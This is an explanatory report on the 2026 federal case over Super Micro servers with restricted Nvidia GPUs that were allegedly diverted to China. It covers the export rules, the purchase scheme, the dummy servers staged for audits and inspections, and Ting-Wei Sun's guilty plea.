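# The guilty plea in the Super Micro AI chip smuggling case

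## The charges, the people and the export rules

On 8 October 2026 Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker from Taiwan, pleaded guilty in federal court in Manhattan to conspiring to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China without a US licence. Prosecutors had charged Sun in March together with two men from Super Micro Computer, the California company that built the servers. One of them, the company's co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, denies the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant.

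The goods in the case are AI servers, which are computers built around several graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips companies use to train and run AI models. Nvidia designs the GPUs, and firms such as Super Micro assemble them into servers for data centres. Sending the most capable of these servers to China requires an export licence, which is permission from the US Commerce Department to send a controlled item to a given country or user. Prosecutors allege that neither the defendants nor Super Micro ever had one.

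### Super Micro and the three defendants

Liaw co-founded Super Micro in 1993 and joined its board in 2023, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report. When he was charged, Liaw, a 71-year-old US citizen from Fremont, California, was also the company's senior vice president for business development. He has since left the board and the company.

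Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, 53, a citizen of Taiwan, worked in the company's office there. Prosecutors called him a general manager in the Department of Justice's March 2026 press release, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, while Supermicro called him a sales manager in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

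Sun, 44, also a citizen of Taiwan, was a Super Micro contractor, not an employee. Prosecutors describe him as a third-party broker and "fixer" who helped arrange orders and hide where the servers were going. Super Micro ended his contract after the charges.

The indictment identifies two other parties only as Company-1 and Broker-1. Company-1 is the Southeast Asian firm that bought the servers. Broker-1 allegedly worked with Sun, another broker, to deceive inspectors.

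### How a chip comes to need a licence

The indictment lists three Nvidia GPUs: the H100, the H200 and the B200. The first two belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the B200 to a newer, faster one. All three do ordinary commercial work, but armies and surveillance agencies can also use their computing power. According to the Justice Department, the Commerce Department restricts items that could add significantly to another country's military potential or to nuclear proliferation, and has formally determined that sending advanced AI chips to China poses an unacceptable risk.

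The export controls are part of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. They cover goods that leave the United States, US-made goods anywhere in the world, and some foreign goods that depend on US technology. Chips that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes for Nvidia can therefore fall under American law even if they have never been in the United States. The rules apply more straightforwardly to the servers in this case, since Super Micro often assembled them in the United States.

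If the export regulations cover an item, its technical characteristics determine how tightly it is controlled. According to a Department of Justice filing in another export case, BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of the most sensitive items and gives each a classification number. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on that number, the destination, the end user and the end use. Advanced AI chips are classified as 3A090 and computers containing them as 4A090, so putting a GPU in a server does not exempt it from control. If a licence is required and no exception applies, the exporter must apply to BIS, which decides with advice from other agencies.

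BIS also publishes how it will review each kind of license application. Under a "presumption of denial" the applicant should expect a refusal, while under "case-by-case review" officials weigh the particular deal. A company that exports without applying for a required license breaks the law under either policy.

Sending goods through a third country does not remove the need for a US licence. A re-export, meaning a shipment of a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another, can require a licence just as the first export can. In this case the servers allegedly went through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, and the last leg, into China, needed a licence, as a direct shipment from California would have. Under the regulations, the destination is the country where the goods are meant to end up, so an exporter that knows they are only passing through the first stop cannot claim it as the destination.

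Whether a sale needs a licence therefore depends largely on the end user, the person or company that will actually keep and use the item, who may not be the buyer named on the purchase order. During most of the period in the indictment, a firm in Thailand or Malaysia could generally buy these servers for its own data centre without a US licence, but needed one if it was buying them for a customer in China. Sending a controlled item to a user or country other than the one declared is called diversion. Prosecutors say the defendants did this by passing off Company-1 as the end user.

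The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This applies even if the company itself operates somewhere else.

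The alleged scheme was a way to get the machines themselves rather than rent time on them. Renting chips abroad was generally lawful, at least until November 2026, and large Chinese technology companies did it. The regulations govern the movement of goods through exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. If a Chinese company pays a foreign-owned data centre in Singapore for time on its GPUs, the data centre still owns the GPUs and nothing is shipped to China.

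### The rules while the servers were moving

Prosecutors say the conspiracy began around October 2023 and the sales to Company-1 took place in 2024 and 2025. The export rules changed several times in those years, but none of the changes lifted the restrictions on exporting these chips to China.

The US first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022. On 17 November 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the headquarters test, which stopped Chinese groups from buying freely through foreign subsidiaries. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (BIS, 2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls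 on advanced semiconductors* (2025) by the law firm Hogan Lovells. In May 2025, before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new requirements.

This left it unclear whether BIS was still enforcing the older headquarters test, which the AI Diffusion Rule had also moved to a different part of the regulations. BIS said in guidance in May 2026 that the test, which dated from 2023, was still in force. The guidance came after the events in the indictment, and a defendant accused of selling to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, might use the delay in their defence. The delay matters less here because prosecutors allege that the servers went into China itself, and the licence requirement for China had been in place since 2022.

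Washington also tightened the rules for less powerful chips. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20, though it allowed some sales later that year, according to PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*.

### Licensing to China in December 2026

The largest relaxation of the export rules came after the alleged shipments. President Trump said in 2025 that he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. Exporters still need a licence, but the bureau now reviews applications for the H200 and similar or weaker chips case by case instead of presuming denial.

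To qualify, a chip must have a "total processing performance" below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is a score that combines how many operations a chip performs per second with the length of the numbers it handles. The H100 and H200 meet both limits, but the B200 does not.

The exporter must show that a sale to China or Macau will not delay orders from American customers, and shipments of a product to the two may not exceed half of what US customers have received. The Chinese buyer must screen its own users. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment before export. Since TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, they must first come to the United States, where they incur a 25 per cent tariff.

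The easier review also applies only to exports from the United States. BIS kept the presumption of denial for re-exports to China from other countries. So even today, an honest application to send the same servers from Southeast Asia to China would probably fail, whichever of the three chips they contained.

Nvidia's H200 sales to China have been intermittent. Washington approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing also limits imports because it wants Chinese firms to depend less on American technology. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress,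 told investors that the company was no longer shipping these products and had no current plans to resume, but she gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). As of December 2026, companies can still apply for licences to sell H200s to China, but Nvidia is not shipping any.

Other rules have become stricter. On 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a licence requirement aimed at rented computing power. BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China.

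*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as a combined processing performance of 12 million across linked sites. That is about 570 chips at the January rule's ceiling, or somewhat more for H200s. Small rentals remain outside the rule. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The firm also describes BIS's current claims about the legality of earlier rentals as contestable, so the old understanding that renting was lawful may end up in dispute.

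The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except when the buyer belongs to a US-headquartered group. BIS cited the risk of diversion. A local firm in any of the five countries can no longer receive servers with these chips simply by declaring itself the end user.

The 2026 relaxations look like a weak legal defence for anyone charged over shipments in 2024 and 2025, although the Washington Times (2026) suggested in March that the administration's policy changes might make the case difficult to prosecute. The January rule is not retroactive, kept the licence requirement, and excluded both the B200 and all re-exports. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), a wartime price-control case, the Supreme Court held that the government may prosecute someone for breaking a regulation that was in force at the time, even if officials have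 since revoked it. A defence lawyer may still benefit from telling a jury that the government now licenses some of the chips it called a danger, but the jury will have to decide whether the defendants agreed to evade the rules, whatever it thinks of the policy behind them.

### The counts and the course of the case

An indictment is a formal accusation by a grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears the prosecutors' evidence in private and decides whether it justifies a trial. The indictment of March 2026 charged each of the three men with the same three counts:

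| Count | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|
| Conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the licence rules | 20 years |
| Conspiring to smuggle goods from the United States | 5 years |
| Conspiring to defraud the United States | 5 years |

All three are conspiracy charges. A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, and the agreement is itself a crime, so prosecutors do not have to trace every server to a building in China. In the third count, "defraud" includes obstructing a government agency's work by deceit, even if the agency loses no money. Congress set the maximum penalties, and the judge decides the actual sentence. Sun's plea in October also covered a fourth count, conspiracy to obstruct justice.

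The main dates so far are these:

- 17 March 2026: Prosecutors file the indictment under seal, which keeps it secret until the arrests. The case number is 1:26-cr-00100, as *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) records.
- 19 March: The court unseals the indictment. Federal authorities arrest Liaw and Sun in California and describe Chang as a fugitive. The case goes to Judge Edgardo Ramos.
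- 1 April: Liaw pleads not guilty in Manhattan, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026).
- 8 October: Sun, who had earlier pleaded not guilty, pleads guilty under an agreement with prosecutors. A court filing makes this public the next day.
- September 2027: The court is due to sentence Sun.

Reports about Chang conflict. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand*, published in May, listed Chang among those who had pleaded not guilty. But Constantin (2026) wrote in October, in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, that Chang had not appeared in court. The October report is more recent and fits better with the Justice Department's description of Chang as a fugitive.

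Liaw, Chang and Sun were charged in the same indictment, but their legal positions now differ. Prosecutors still have to prove their allegations against Liaw and Chang, whom the law presumes innocent. Sun's guilty plea is an admission that binds only him. It establishes his guilt of the four crimes, but it does not confirm every statement in the indictment or convict anyone he may have conspired with. No jury has yet reached a verdict in this case. At a trial, the defence could challenge the evidence, and the jurors could convict only if they were all sure of guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

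Some of the best-known claims about the case come from unnamed sources, not the court record. Bloomberg cited such sources when it reported who Company-1 is and said Alibaba was one of the final customers. Alibaba denies any involvement, and as of that report in May, US authorities had not publicly accused it of wrongdoing.

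## How the servers were bought and sent to China

According to prosecutors, the servers went to China, but the paperwork showed them going no further than Southeast Asia. Company-1 ordered the servers from Super Micro and took delivery of them, but the customers who had asked for them were in China. Most public information about the route comes from the March indictment and the accompanying press release. In the release, prosecutors describe how the orders generally worked but do not trace any single server from the factory to a Chinese data centre.

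### From a Chinese customer to a purchase order

Orders allegedly began with outside brokers who had customers in China and who, according to the Department of Justice, worked closely with Liaw and Chang. Sun and Broker-1 were two of these brokers, whom prosecutors described as a "rotating cast." The brokers, the defendants and executives of Company-1 allegedly used encrypted messaging apps to decide how many servers Company-1 should order and where in China they should go.

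If prosecutors can prove that the group discussed Chinese addresses this early, it will help them considerably, because it would mean the people involved knew the real destination when Company-1 placed its order.

Liaw and Chang then allegedly directed executives at Company-1 to send Super Micro a purchase order, as if the servers were for Company-1's own use. Company-1 did buy the servers, and Super Micro did deliver them, but prosecutors say the order misrepresented who would keep them.

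The payments went through financial institutions in the Southern District of New York, the federal court district that includes Manhattan, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. None of the known stops on the servers' route is in New York, so the payments are probably one reason prosecutors there have the case. US Attorney Jay Clayton said the defendants aimed to drive sales and generate revenue. The Justice Department did not explain in its release how the Chinese customers paid Company-1 or what the brokers earned.

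### Approval inside Super Micro

Securing the servers took more than a purchase order, because Nvidia's best GPUs were scarce and server makers had to decide which customers would get them. CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* reproduces long passages of the indictment, in which prosecutors say that Company-1 used its orders to "reserve and purchase large allocations" of servers. Super Micro had to approve those allocations internally, and its compliance team, which was responsible for keeping sales within export law, could also hold up a shipment.

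Most of the false paperwork that prosecutors describe dates from this stage. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared documents and sent messages that presented Company-1 as the end user. Chang allegedly also helped produce false lease agreements that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. A compliance officer would naturally ask about leases, because AI servers need a building with a lot of power and cooling, and a customer that buys far more servers than it can house is probably buying for someone else.

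When Super Micro's staff asked about the purchases, the defendants allegedly used encrypted apps to exchange draft answers containing false information about Company-1's sales and operations. They also allegedly pressed members of the compliance team to release shipments. The team sometimes stopped deliveries and sent auditors to Company-1's warehouses, where the defendants allegedly had dummy servers in place.

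If this is right, Super Micro's compliance team would have found it unusually hard to tell whether the customer was lying, because a co-founder of the company and a manager in its Taiwan office were allegedly helping the customer to lie. Both were well placed to learn what the team wanted to see.

### From the factory to China

Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States. It then shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1, the customer named on the order, elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Up to this point the servers travelled openly, supported by the claim that Company-1 was the end user. If that claim was false, even the shipment from the United States to Taiwan needed a licence.

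Prosecutors allege that in Southeast Asia, Company-1, in consultation with the defendants, used a shipping and logistics company to repack the servers in unmarked boxes to conceal their contents. The boxes then went to China. In their press release, prosecutors did not name the logistics company or say which border crossings the boxes used and what anyone declared to customs on this last leg, so the public account has the least detail about how the servers entered China.

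### How much Company-1 bought and how much reached China

Three sums from the indictment recur in reports about the case:

| Amount | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $99.7 million | April to June 2024 | Super Micro's revenue from Company-1 |
| About $2.5 billion | 2024 and 2025 | Servers that Company-1 bought |
| At least about $510 million | Late April to mid-May 2025 | US-assembled servers diverted to China |

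The $99.7 million made Company-1 Super Micro's eleventh most profitable customer worldwide in that quarter, according to CRN. Its business with Super Micro grew a great deal afterwards. The Wire China (2026) calculated that one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025 came from Company-1.

Prosecutors use the $2.5 billion figure for what Company-1 bought from Super Micro at the defendants' direction. They allege that "massive quantities" of servers reached China, but the only sum their press release gives for diverted servers is the $510 million. Journalists often treat the $2.5 billion as the value of the smuggled goods. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026) does so in its headline, although the article also describes the figure as the total value of sales.

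That sum is deliberately limited to about three weeks out of two years and to servers that Super Micro assembled in the United States, whereas the $2.5 billion also includes servers from elsewhere. It is a minimum for those weeks, and prosecutors do not present it as the total for the scheme.

The diverted servers could be worth anywhere from $510 million to roughly $2.5 billion in total. Some evidence points to the upper part of that range. The law firm BLB&G, which has sued Super Micro on behalf of shareholders, said the indictment alleges that most of the $2.5 billion worth of servers ended up in China, which would mean more than $1.25 billion worth. However, the firm's clients stand to gain from a high figure, and the Justice Department gave no such share in its release. Prosecutors also say that servers supposed to be in Company-1's warehouses in August 2025 had already gone to China,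 but some of those may belong to the spring batch.

The number of servers is even less certain. The announcement from Justice Department headquarters in Washington, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, quotes an FBI official, James Barnacle, referring to "hundreds of servers" going to Chinese customers. The Manhattan prosecutors' version has him referring to "significant quantities." "Hundreds" could describe the spring batch, since 999 servers for $510 million would have cost about $510,000 each. It could hardly cover the whole $2.5 billion, which would come to at least $2.5 million per server.

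### When the scheme began

Some reports date the scheme to October 2023 and others to 2024 because they refer to different events in the indictment. AsiaOne says the alleged conspiracy began around October 2023, when Sun and others started planning to send servers to China without licences. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* says the defendants allegedly caused sales to Company-1 from "about 2024 onward".

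### OBON, Siam AI and Alibaba

Prosecutors have not publicly identified Company-1 or its Chinese customers. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that Company-1 was OBON Corp., a little-known Bangkok firm, and that some of the servers had gone to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, one of several end customers. Bloomberg cited anonymous "people familiar with the matter" without saying where they worked or how they knew. The Manhattan prosecutors and BIS declined to comment. Reuters wrote the same day that it could not immediately verify the report.

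Import records give some independent support to the claim about OBON. Prosecutors say that Super Micro paused shipments to Company-1 in October 2024, after a rapid rise in sales. Bloomberg found in records from Big Trade Data, which compiles customs data, that OBON's imports under the trade code for AI servers fell steeply at about the same time. They began to recover in 2025, climbed sharply in April and May, and had slowed again by the time Super Micro ordered another review that summer.

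One would expect this pattern if OBON were Company-1, but it does not prove that, because an importer's purchases can fall for many reasons and the trade code is not specific to Super Micro. The records also cover only OBON's imports, so they do not show whether any servers later went to China or whether Alibaba was involved. Publicly, the allegation about Alibaba rests only on Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

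Alibaba rejects that account. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had no business relationship with Super Micro, OBON or any broker in the indictment, and had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Alibaba is also one of the Chinese companies known to rent chips in data centres abroad, which gave it another way to get computing power.

Bloomberg found no public response from OBON. The phone number on the company's website no longer worked, and nobody replied to an email. When a reporter visited OBON's official address in Bangkok, a building employee confirmed that OBON staff worked there but refused to let the reporter in.

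The report was particularly embarrassing in Thailand because of OBON's connection to Siam AI, the company at the centre of the country's effort to build its own AI computing. In a May 2024 press release, OBON said it was behind the creation of Siam AI and would install Nvidia servers in a small data centre in Bangkok. Siam AI had become a separate company four months earlier. It later became Thailand's first official Nvidia Cloud Partner, and in December 2024 it hosted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a public event.

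The two companies also shared a chief executive, Ratanaphon Wongnapachant, a nephew of the former prime minister Thaksin Shinawatra. He runs Siam AI and, according to the same press release, was still OBON's chief executive in May 2024. He told Bloomberg that he had left OBON when he launched Siam AI, and so declined to comment on the suspicions about OBON. He said Siam AI was "not involved in this" and imported GPUs for its own use.

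It is unclear how close the companies remained. The lobby directory at OBON's official address listed Siam AI but not OBON. Siam AI said that it had an independent headquarters, did not share an office with OBON and was committed to following US export law, but it did not explain the relationship further. A person familiar with Siam AI's operations told Bloomberg that the company had obtained AI servers in Thailand from several suppliers, including OBON.

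If OBON is Company-1 and sold some of its Super Micro servers to Siam AI, part of the $2.5 billion worth of servers may have stayed in Thailand lawfully. Bloomberg did not report how many servers OBON supplied, when it supplied them or who made them, so nobody can yet calculate how much, if any, to subtract from the total. Nothing in its report shows that Siam AI took part in sending servers to China.

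When Bloomberg published its report, US authorities had not charged OBON or Alibaba or publicly accused either of wrongdoing. News coverage up to early December 2026 reports no charges against either company since then. AsiaOne's article on Sun's guilty plea in October mentions neither company.

### The rush before May 2025

The spring surge in OBON's imports came just before 15 May 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to start requiring a licence for exports to Thailand. The same requirement was due to begin elsewhere in Southeast Asia, so the deadline would have mattered to Company-1 even if Bloomberg's sources were wrong about which country it was in.

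The rule would have let BIS check large orders before they left for Southeast Asia, including orders secretly bound for China. The bureau could have asked who the buyer was and where it would run the servers. False leases might have satisfied the bureau too, but Company-1 would have had to convince government officials as well as Super Micro's staff.

Messages in the indictment suggest that Liaw was paying attention to the deadline. Gerut reports that in January 2025, after the rule was announced, Liaw texted an executive at Company-1: "We need to speed these up before May 13!" (The official deadline was May 15.) A few days later he wrote, "We can ship all your 512 x B200 by Feb", and again urged the executive to move fast. Gerut takes 512 to be the number of GPUs. A server usually holds eight B200s, so that would be 64 servers, a small part of what Company-1 bought.

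Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China from late April to mid-May, almost exactly up to the deadline. That is about a fifth of the value of Company-1's purchases over two years, and five times Super Micro's revenue from Company-1 in the entire April to June quarter a year earlier. Super Micro's compliance team paused shipments to Company-1 that April but soon lifted the hold.

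The timing and Liaw's messages about the deadline do not prove that anyone was smuggling, because an honest supplier with an honest customer in Thailand would also have wanted to deliver before the licence requirement began.

Other messages are harder to explain as ordinary sales talk. In March 2025, the Company-1 executive sent Liaw a news article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw tried to reassure the executive and kept asking about GPU orders. In August, a broker sent Liaw a link to a Justice Department press release about more chip smuggling arrests. Liaw replied with sobbing emojis and, prosecutors say, continued working with Chang and Sun.

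A jury could conclude from these exchanges that the people involved recognised that the news was about business like their own. The defence could reply that anyone who sold GPUs in Southeast Asia in 2025 had reason to worry about such arrests, and that an emoji is poor evidence of what a person knew. The jury's view may depend largely on the surrounding messages, especially any that name addresses in China.

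The Trump administration dropped the rule before the deadline, so the licence requirement for Thailand never took effect. If the prosecutors' dates are right, the rule's main effect on Company-1's trade was to speed up shipments. Company-1 could keep ordering without a licence as long as Super Micro accepted it as the end user. Liaw was still placing new orders in August, according to the indictment.

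By May 2026, Bloomberg counted three times that the US government had planned or considered controls on chip exports to Thailand without carrying them through, including the AI Diffusion Rule. Officials had drafted one of the three proposals specifically to stop smuggling. A licence requirement for Thailand came only with the BIS rule of November 2026, about a year and a half after the spring surge.

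## Dummy servers and the inspections

Between October 2024 and December 2025, Super Micro and the US government intervened at least five times in the sales to Company-1. Super Micro audited the customer twice and briefly stopped deliveries twice. BIS then asked for a halt to all shipments, and finally US officials arranged to inspect the servers. Prosecutors say that the real servers had already gone to China, and that the defendants put out thousands of non-working replicas, or dummy servers, for the inspectors to find.

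### The October 2024 audit

According to Bloomberg's account of the indictment, a rapid rise in sales to Company-1 led Super Micro to make its first check, an audit of the customer, and to pause shipments in October 2024.

Fast growth was a weaker warning sign in this business than in most. Super Micro's revenue rose 110 per cent in its 2024 fiscal year, to $14.9 billion, according to City of Hialeah Employees’ Retirement System's *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), a shareholder lawsuit against the company. A compliance team that blocked every customer whose orders were rising fast would have cut off much of the company's trade.

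There was already public evidence that Super Micro's servers were getting into China. The complaint cites an April 2024 Reuters report that Chinese universities and research institutes had obtained restricted Nvidia chips inside servers made by Super Micro and others. Super Micro told Reuters that it investigated whenever it learned that a third party had exported its products without a required licence. After that report, the company had good reason to ask where a fast-growing buyer in Southeast Asia was putting the servers it bought.

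If Company-1 is OBON, the import records suggest that the pause sharply reduced deliveries, but only until 2025. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to remove the compliance team's holds and undermine its reviews, but Bloomberg did not report what the auditors examined in October or why Super Micro resumed deliveries.

### A public warning about serial numbers

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that five people involved in smuggling said they had so far avoided detection in recent Super Micro inspections, according to a summary in The Edge Malaysia. The Commerce Department had asked Nvidia how its chips were reaching China, and Nvidia had asked Super Micro and other large distributors to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia.

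Some customers copied the serial numbers of the servers they had bought from Super Micro and attached them to other servers they had access to. Business Standard's *US' commerce dept asks Nvidia to probe how chips ended up* reports that in some cases smugglers also changed the serial number in the server's operating system, so that anyone who switched the machine on to check its number would also be misled.

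These claims come from anonymous sources, and neither summary connects them to Company-1. But The Information attributed the copied numbers to a person close to Super Micro, so someone in or close to the company apparently knew about the copying eight months before the August 2025 audit. Super Micro said at the time that it followed all US export requirements and investigated any violation it learned of.

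### The April 2025 hold

Super Micro's compliance team paused shipments to Company-1 again in April 2025 and quickly lifted the hold. Bloomberg's account does not give a reason for the pause or mention a visit to the customer before deliveries resumed.

This check could have prevented more than any other. The batch of servers that allegedly went to China that spring averaged about $24 million a day. Holding shipments until someone had inspected the earlier deliveries might have kept most of that batch out of China.

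The compliance team could keep the hold in place without proof of smuggling, because a supplier can delay a sale while it asks questions. A few weeks' delay would have annoyed an honest customer and perhaps lost Super Micro some business, but Super Micro could not get the servers back once a dishonest customer had moved them across the border. The team therefore had a strong reason to wait even if it thought Company-1 was probably honest. However, the people allegedly pressing for release included a co-founder who sat on the board.

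### The August 2025 audit

That summer the compliance team ordered another review of Company-1. The defendants allegedly prepared for it by staging dummy servers where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its purchases. Bloomberg reported that prosecutors attribute some of the staging to Sun. The Department of Justice published photographs of dummy servers in a warehouse that Company-1 had rented.

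If each dummy stood in for a missing server, thousands of real servers had left by August 2025, far more than the "hundreds" mentioned by FBI official James Barnacle. The number of dummies may not exactly match the number of missing servers, since the defendants could have shown the same dummies at more than one location.

Prosecutors say Chang worked with Company-1's executives to manage access during audits and arranged for a "friendly" auditor, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Company-1 also allegedly paid for off-site entertainment for one of Super Micro's auditors during the August visit. Neither account of the indictment makes clear whether this was the "friendly" auditor.

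Company-1 was the firm under review, so an auditor who accepted its entertainment would have been less independent of it. The entertainment does not prove that the auditor ignored anything, and the indictment charges no auditor with a crime.

In *Super Micro*, an analysis of the indictment, Usvyatsky (2026) points out that the defendants allegedly faked compliance during inspections as well as fabricating paperwork. Companies often inspect goods in person because they do not trust the documents. In this case, an auditor who reported seeing rows of servers would have made the false documents more believable.

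### The government's request to stop shipments

Several days after the August visit, BIS requested a hold on all shipments to Company-1. The request was still in effect when prosecutors filed the indictment in March 2026.

Bloomberg did not report what prompted the request, which makes the August audit hard to judge. The auditors may have noticed something wrong and Super Micro may have told the government. In that case, the audit worked despite the dummy servers. BIS may equally have acted on its own information, and the timing may be a coincidence. Fortune (2026) quoted an observer saying that the scheme was "apparently" not "detected by the compliance function." That fits the second possibility better, although the compliance team was suspicious enough to stop shipments twice and order two audits.

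The request was harder to get around than Super Micro's own holds, because Liaw and Chang could press colleagues to release a shipment but had no such influence over BIS. Super Micro would also have taken a serious legal risk by ignoring the request. Under the export regulations, a company can "know" that a diversion will happen if it is aware of a high probability that it will, and a government request to stop supplying a customer is a strong sign of that probability.

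The hold could keep further servers from reaching Company-1, but it came too late for the spring shipments.

### The December 2025 inspection

In December the Commerce Department arranged a post-shipment verification, a visit by US officials to check that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. The defendants allegedly reused some of the dummies from August. A good result might have persuaded BIS to let shipments resume, though prosecutors do not give this as the motive in their press release.

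Sun and Broker-1 allegedly prepared the dummies at a warehouse that Company-1 rented, where surveillance cameras recorded them. According to the Department of Justice, they unboxed the dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on both the boxes and the dummies, and then repacked the dummies in Super Micro's boxes. They probably used the hair dryer because heat softens the glue, making stickers easier to peel off without tearing.

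The Justice Department mentions no genuine servers in its description of the footage, and prosecutors say the real ones had gone to China before the August audit. Several news reports described the scene incorrectly. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis wrote in a Reuters report that the labels were taken off the real machines and put on dummies, and Tom's Hardware described the footage as showing people moving stickers from genuine servers to empty shells.

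The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* describes a dummy server "waiting for the auditors," which could suggest Super Micro's own audit. But the hair-dryer footage in the Justice Department's release comes from preparations for the Commerce Department's inspection. The difference matters because federal officials were now being deceived, which could support the charge of conspiring to defraud the United States.

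Prosecutors do not explain in the release where the stickers came from. Someone may have taken them off the real servers months earlier, or printed copies. The boxes may have been the real servers' original Super Micro packaging, left behind when the servers allegedly travelled on to China in unmarked boxes. The stickers may have needed changing because the officials had a different list of serial numbers from the one Super Micro's auditors had used in August, but this is only a guess.

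China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reported that Sun's guilty plea covers conspiracies to defraud the country and obstruct justice. The plea alone does not mean that Sun admitted every detail of the warehouse scene.

It is also unclear whether the dummy servers fooled anyone in December. The Justice Department calls the staging "an attempt to pass an inspection" but does not say whether it succeeded, who owned the cameras, or when investigators obtained the footage. If investigators had the footage before the visit, the officials may have known the servers were dummies. The staging did not get shipments restarted, and federal agents arrested Sun about three months later.

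### What a serial number can prove

Serial numbers help track honest customers' equipment, but a matching number shows only that the box carries the right sticker. To conclude that the right server is inside, an inspector must also assume that nobody has moved or copied the sticker. A smuggler would move or copy it, and the buyer has every number it needs because the numbers arrive with the servers.

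Checking more stickers would not have solved this problem. If the defendants had labelled every dummy correctly, an inspector could have scanned thousands and found no mistakes.

Switching on a few machines would have been a much better test, because the dummies did not work. If nine out of ten servers in a warehouse were dummies, an inspector who tried to start three at random would have a 99.9 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy. The inspector would need some help and a suitable power supply, since these servers are heavy and use a lot of electricity.

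A smuggler could prepare for this test too, by keeping a few real servers near the door and steering the visitor towards them. The inspector therefore has to choose which machines to test, so Chang's alleged control over access would have mattered. The inspector also should not rely on the serial number that the server displays, because smugglers reportedly altered it. A timed, demanding calculation would be harder to fake, because an empty case or a much weaker computer could not keep up.

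Even a successful test shows only that a server was there that day, and the customer could send it to China the next. Network records could help fill the gap between visits. A server in use may download software updates, contact its manufacturer for support or exchange data with other machines. These connections leave a record of when it was running and sometimes roughly where.

These records also have weaknesses. A user in China can route traffic through another country, and some legitimate customers keep their servers off the public internet for security. Still, if a customer had bought thousands of servers in the spring and none had shown any sign of use by August, Super Micro would have had good reason to ask why.

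How much notice the customer had also mattered. Sun and Broker-1 allegedly prepared the warehouse before the officials came, so they must have known about the visit. A surprise inspection would have given them less time to prepare, but US officials generally need permission to enter a private warehouse in a foreign country.

### Servers without a data centre

The simplest warning sign was that the servers were in warehouses at all. AI servers are expensive and lose value as faster models come out, so a buyer normally wants to use them quickly. In December, Sun and Broker-1 allegedly packed the dummies in Super Micro's boxes, as if they were new, uninstalled servers. If Super Micro had complied with the BIS hold since August, any real servers in those boxes would have been idle for at least three months.

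This can have an innocent explanation. Data centres often open late, and a company may buy scarce servers while it can and store them until the building is ready. Company-1 could have used that excuse, and the allegedly false leases would have supported it.

Company-1 would have needed a large data centre, or several smaller ones, to run $2.5 billion worth of servers. Even at a fairly high price of $500,000 each, that sum would buy 5,000 servers. A server with eight of these GPUs uses roughly 10 to 14 kilowatts at full load, so 5,000 would need 50 to 70 megawatts, before counting cooling. OBON may be Company-1, and the only site of its own that Bloomberg described was a "small data center" in Bangkok.

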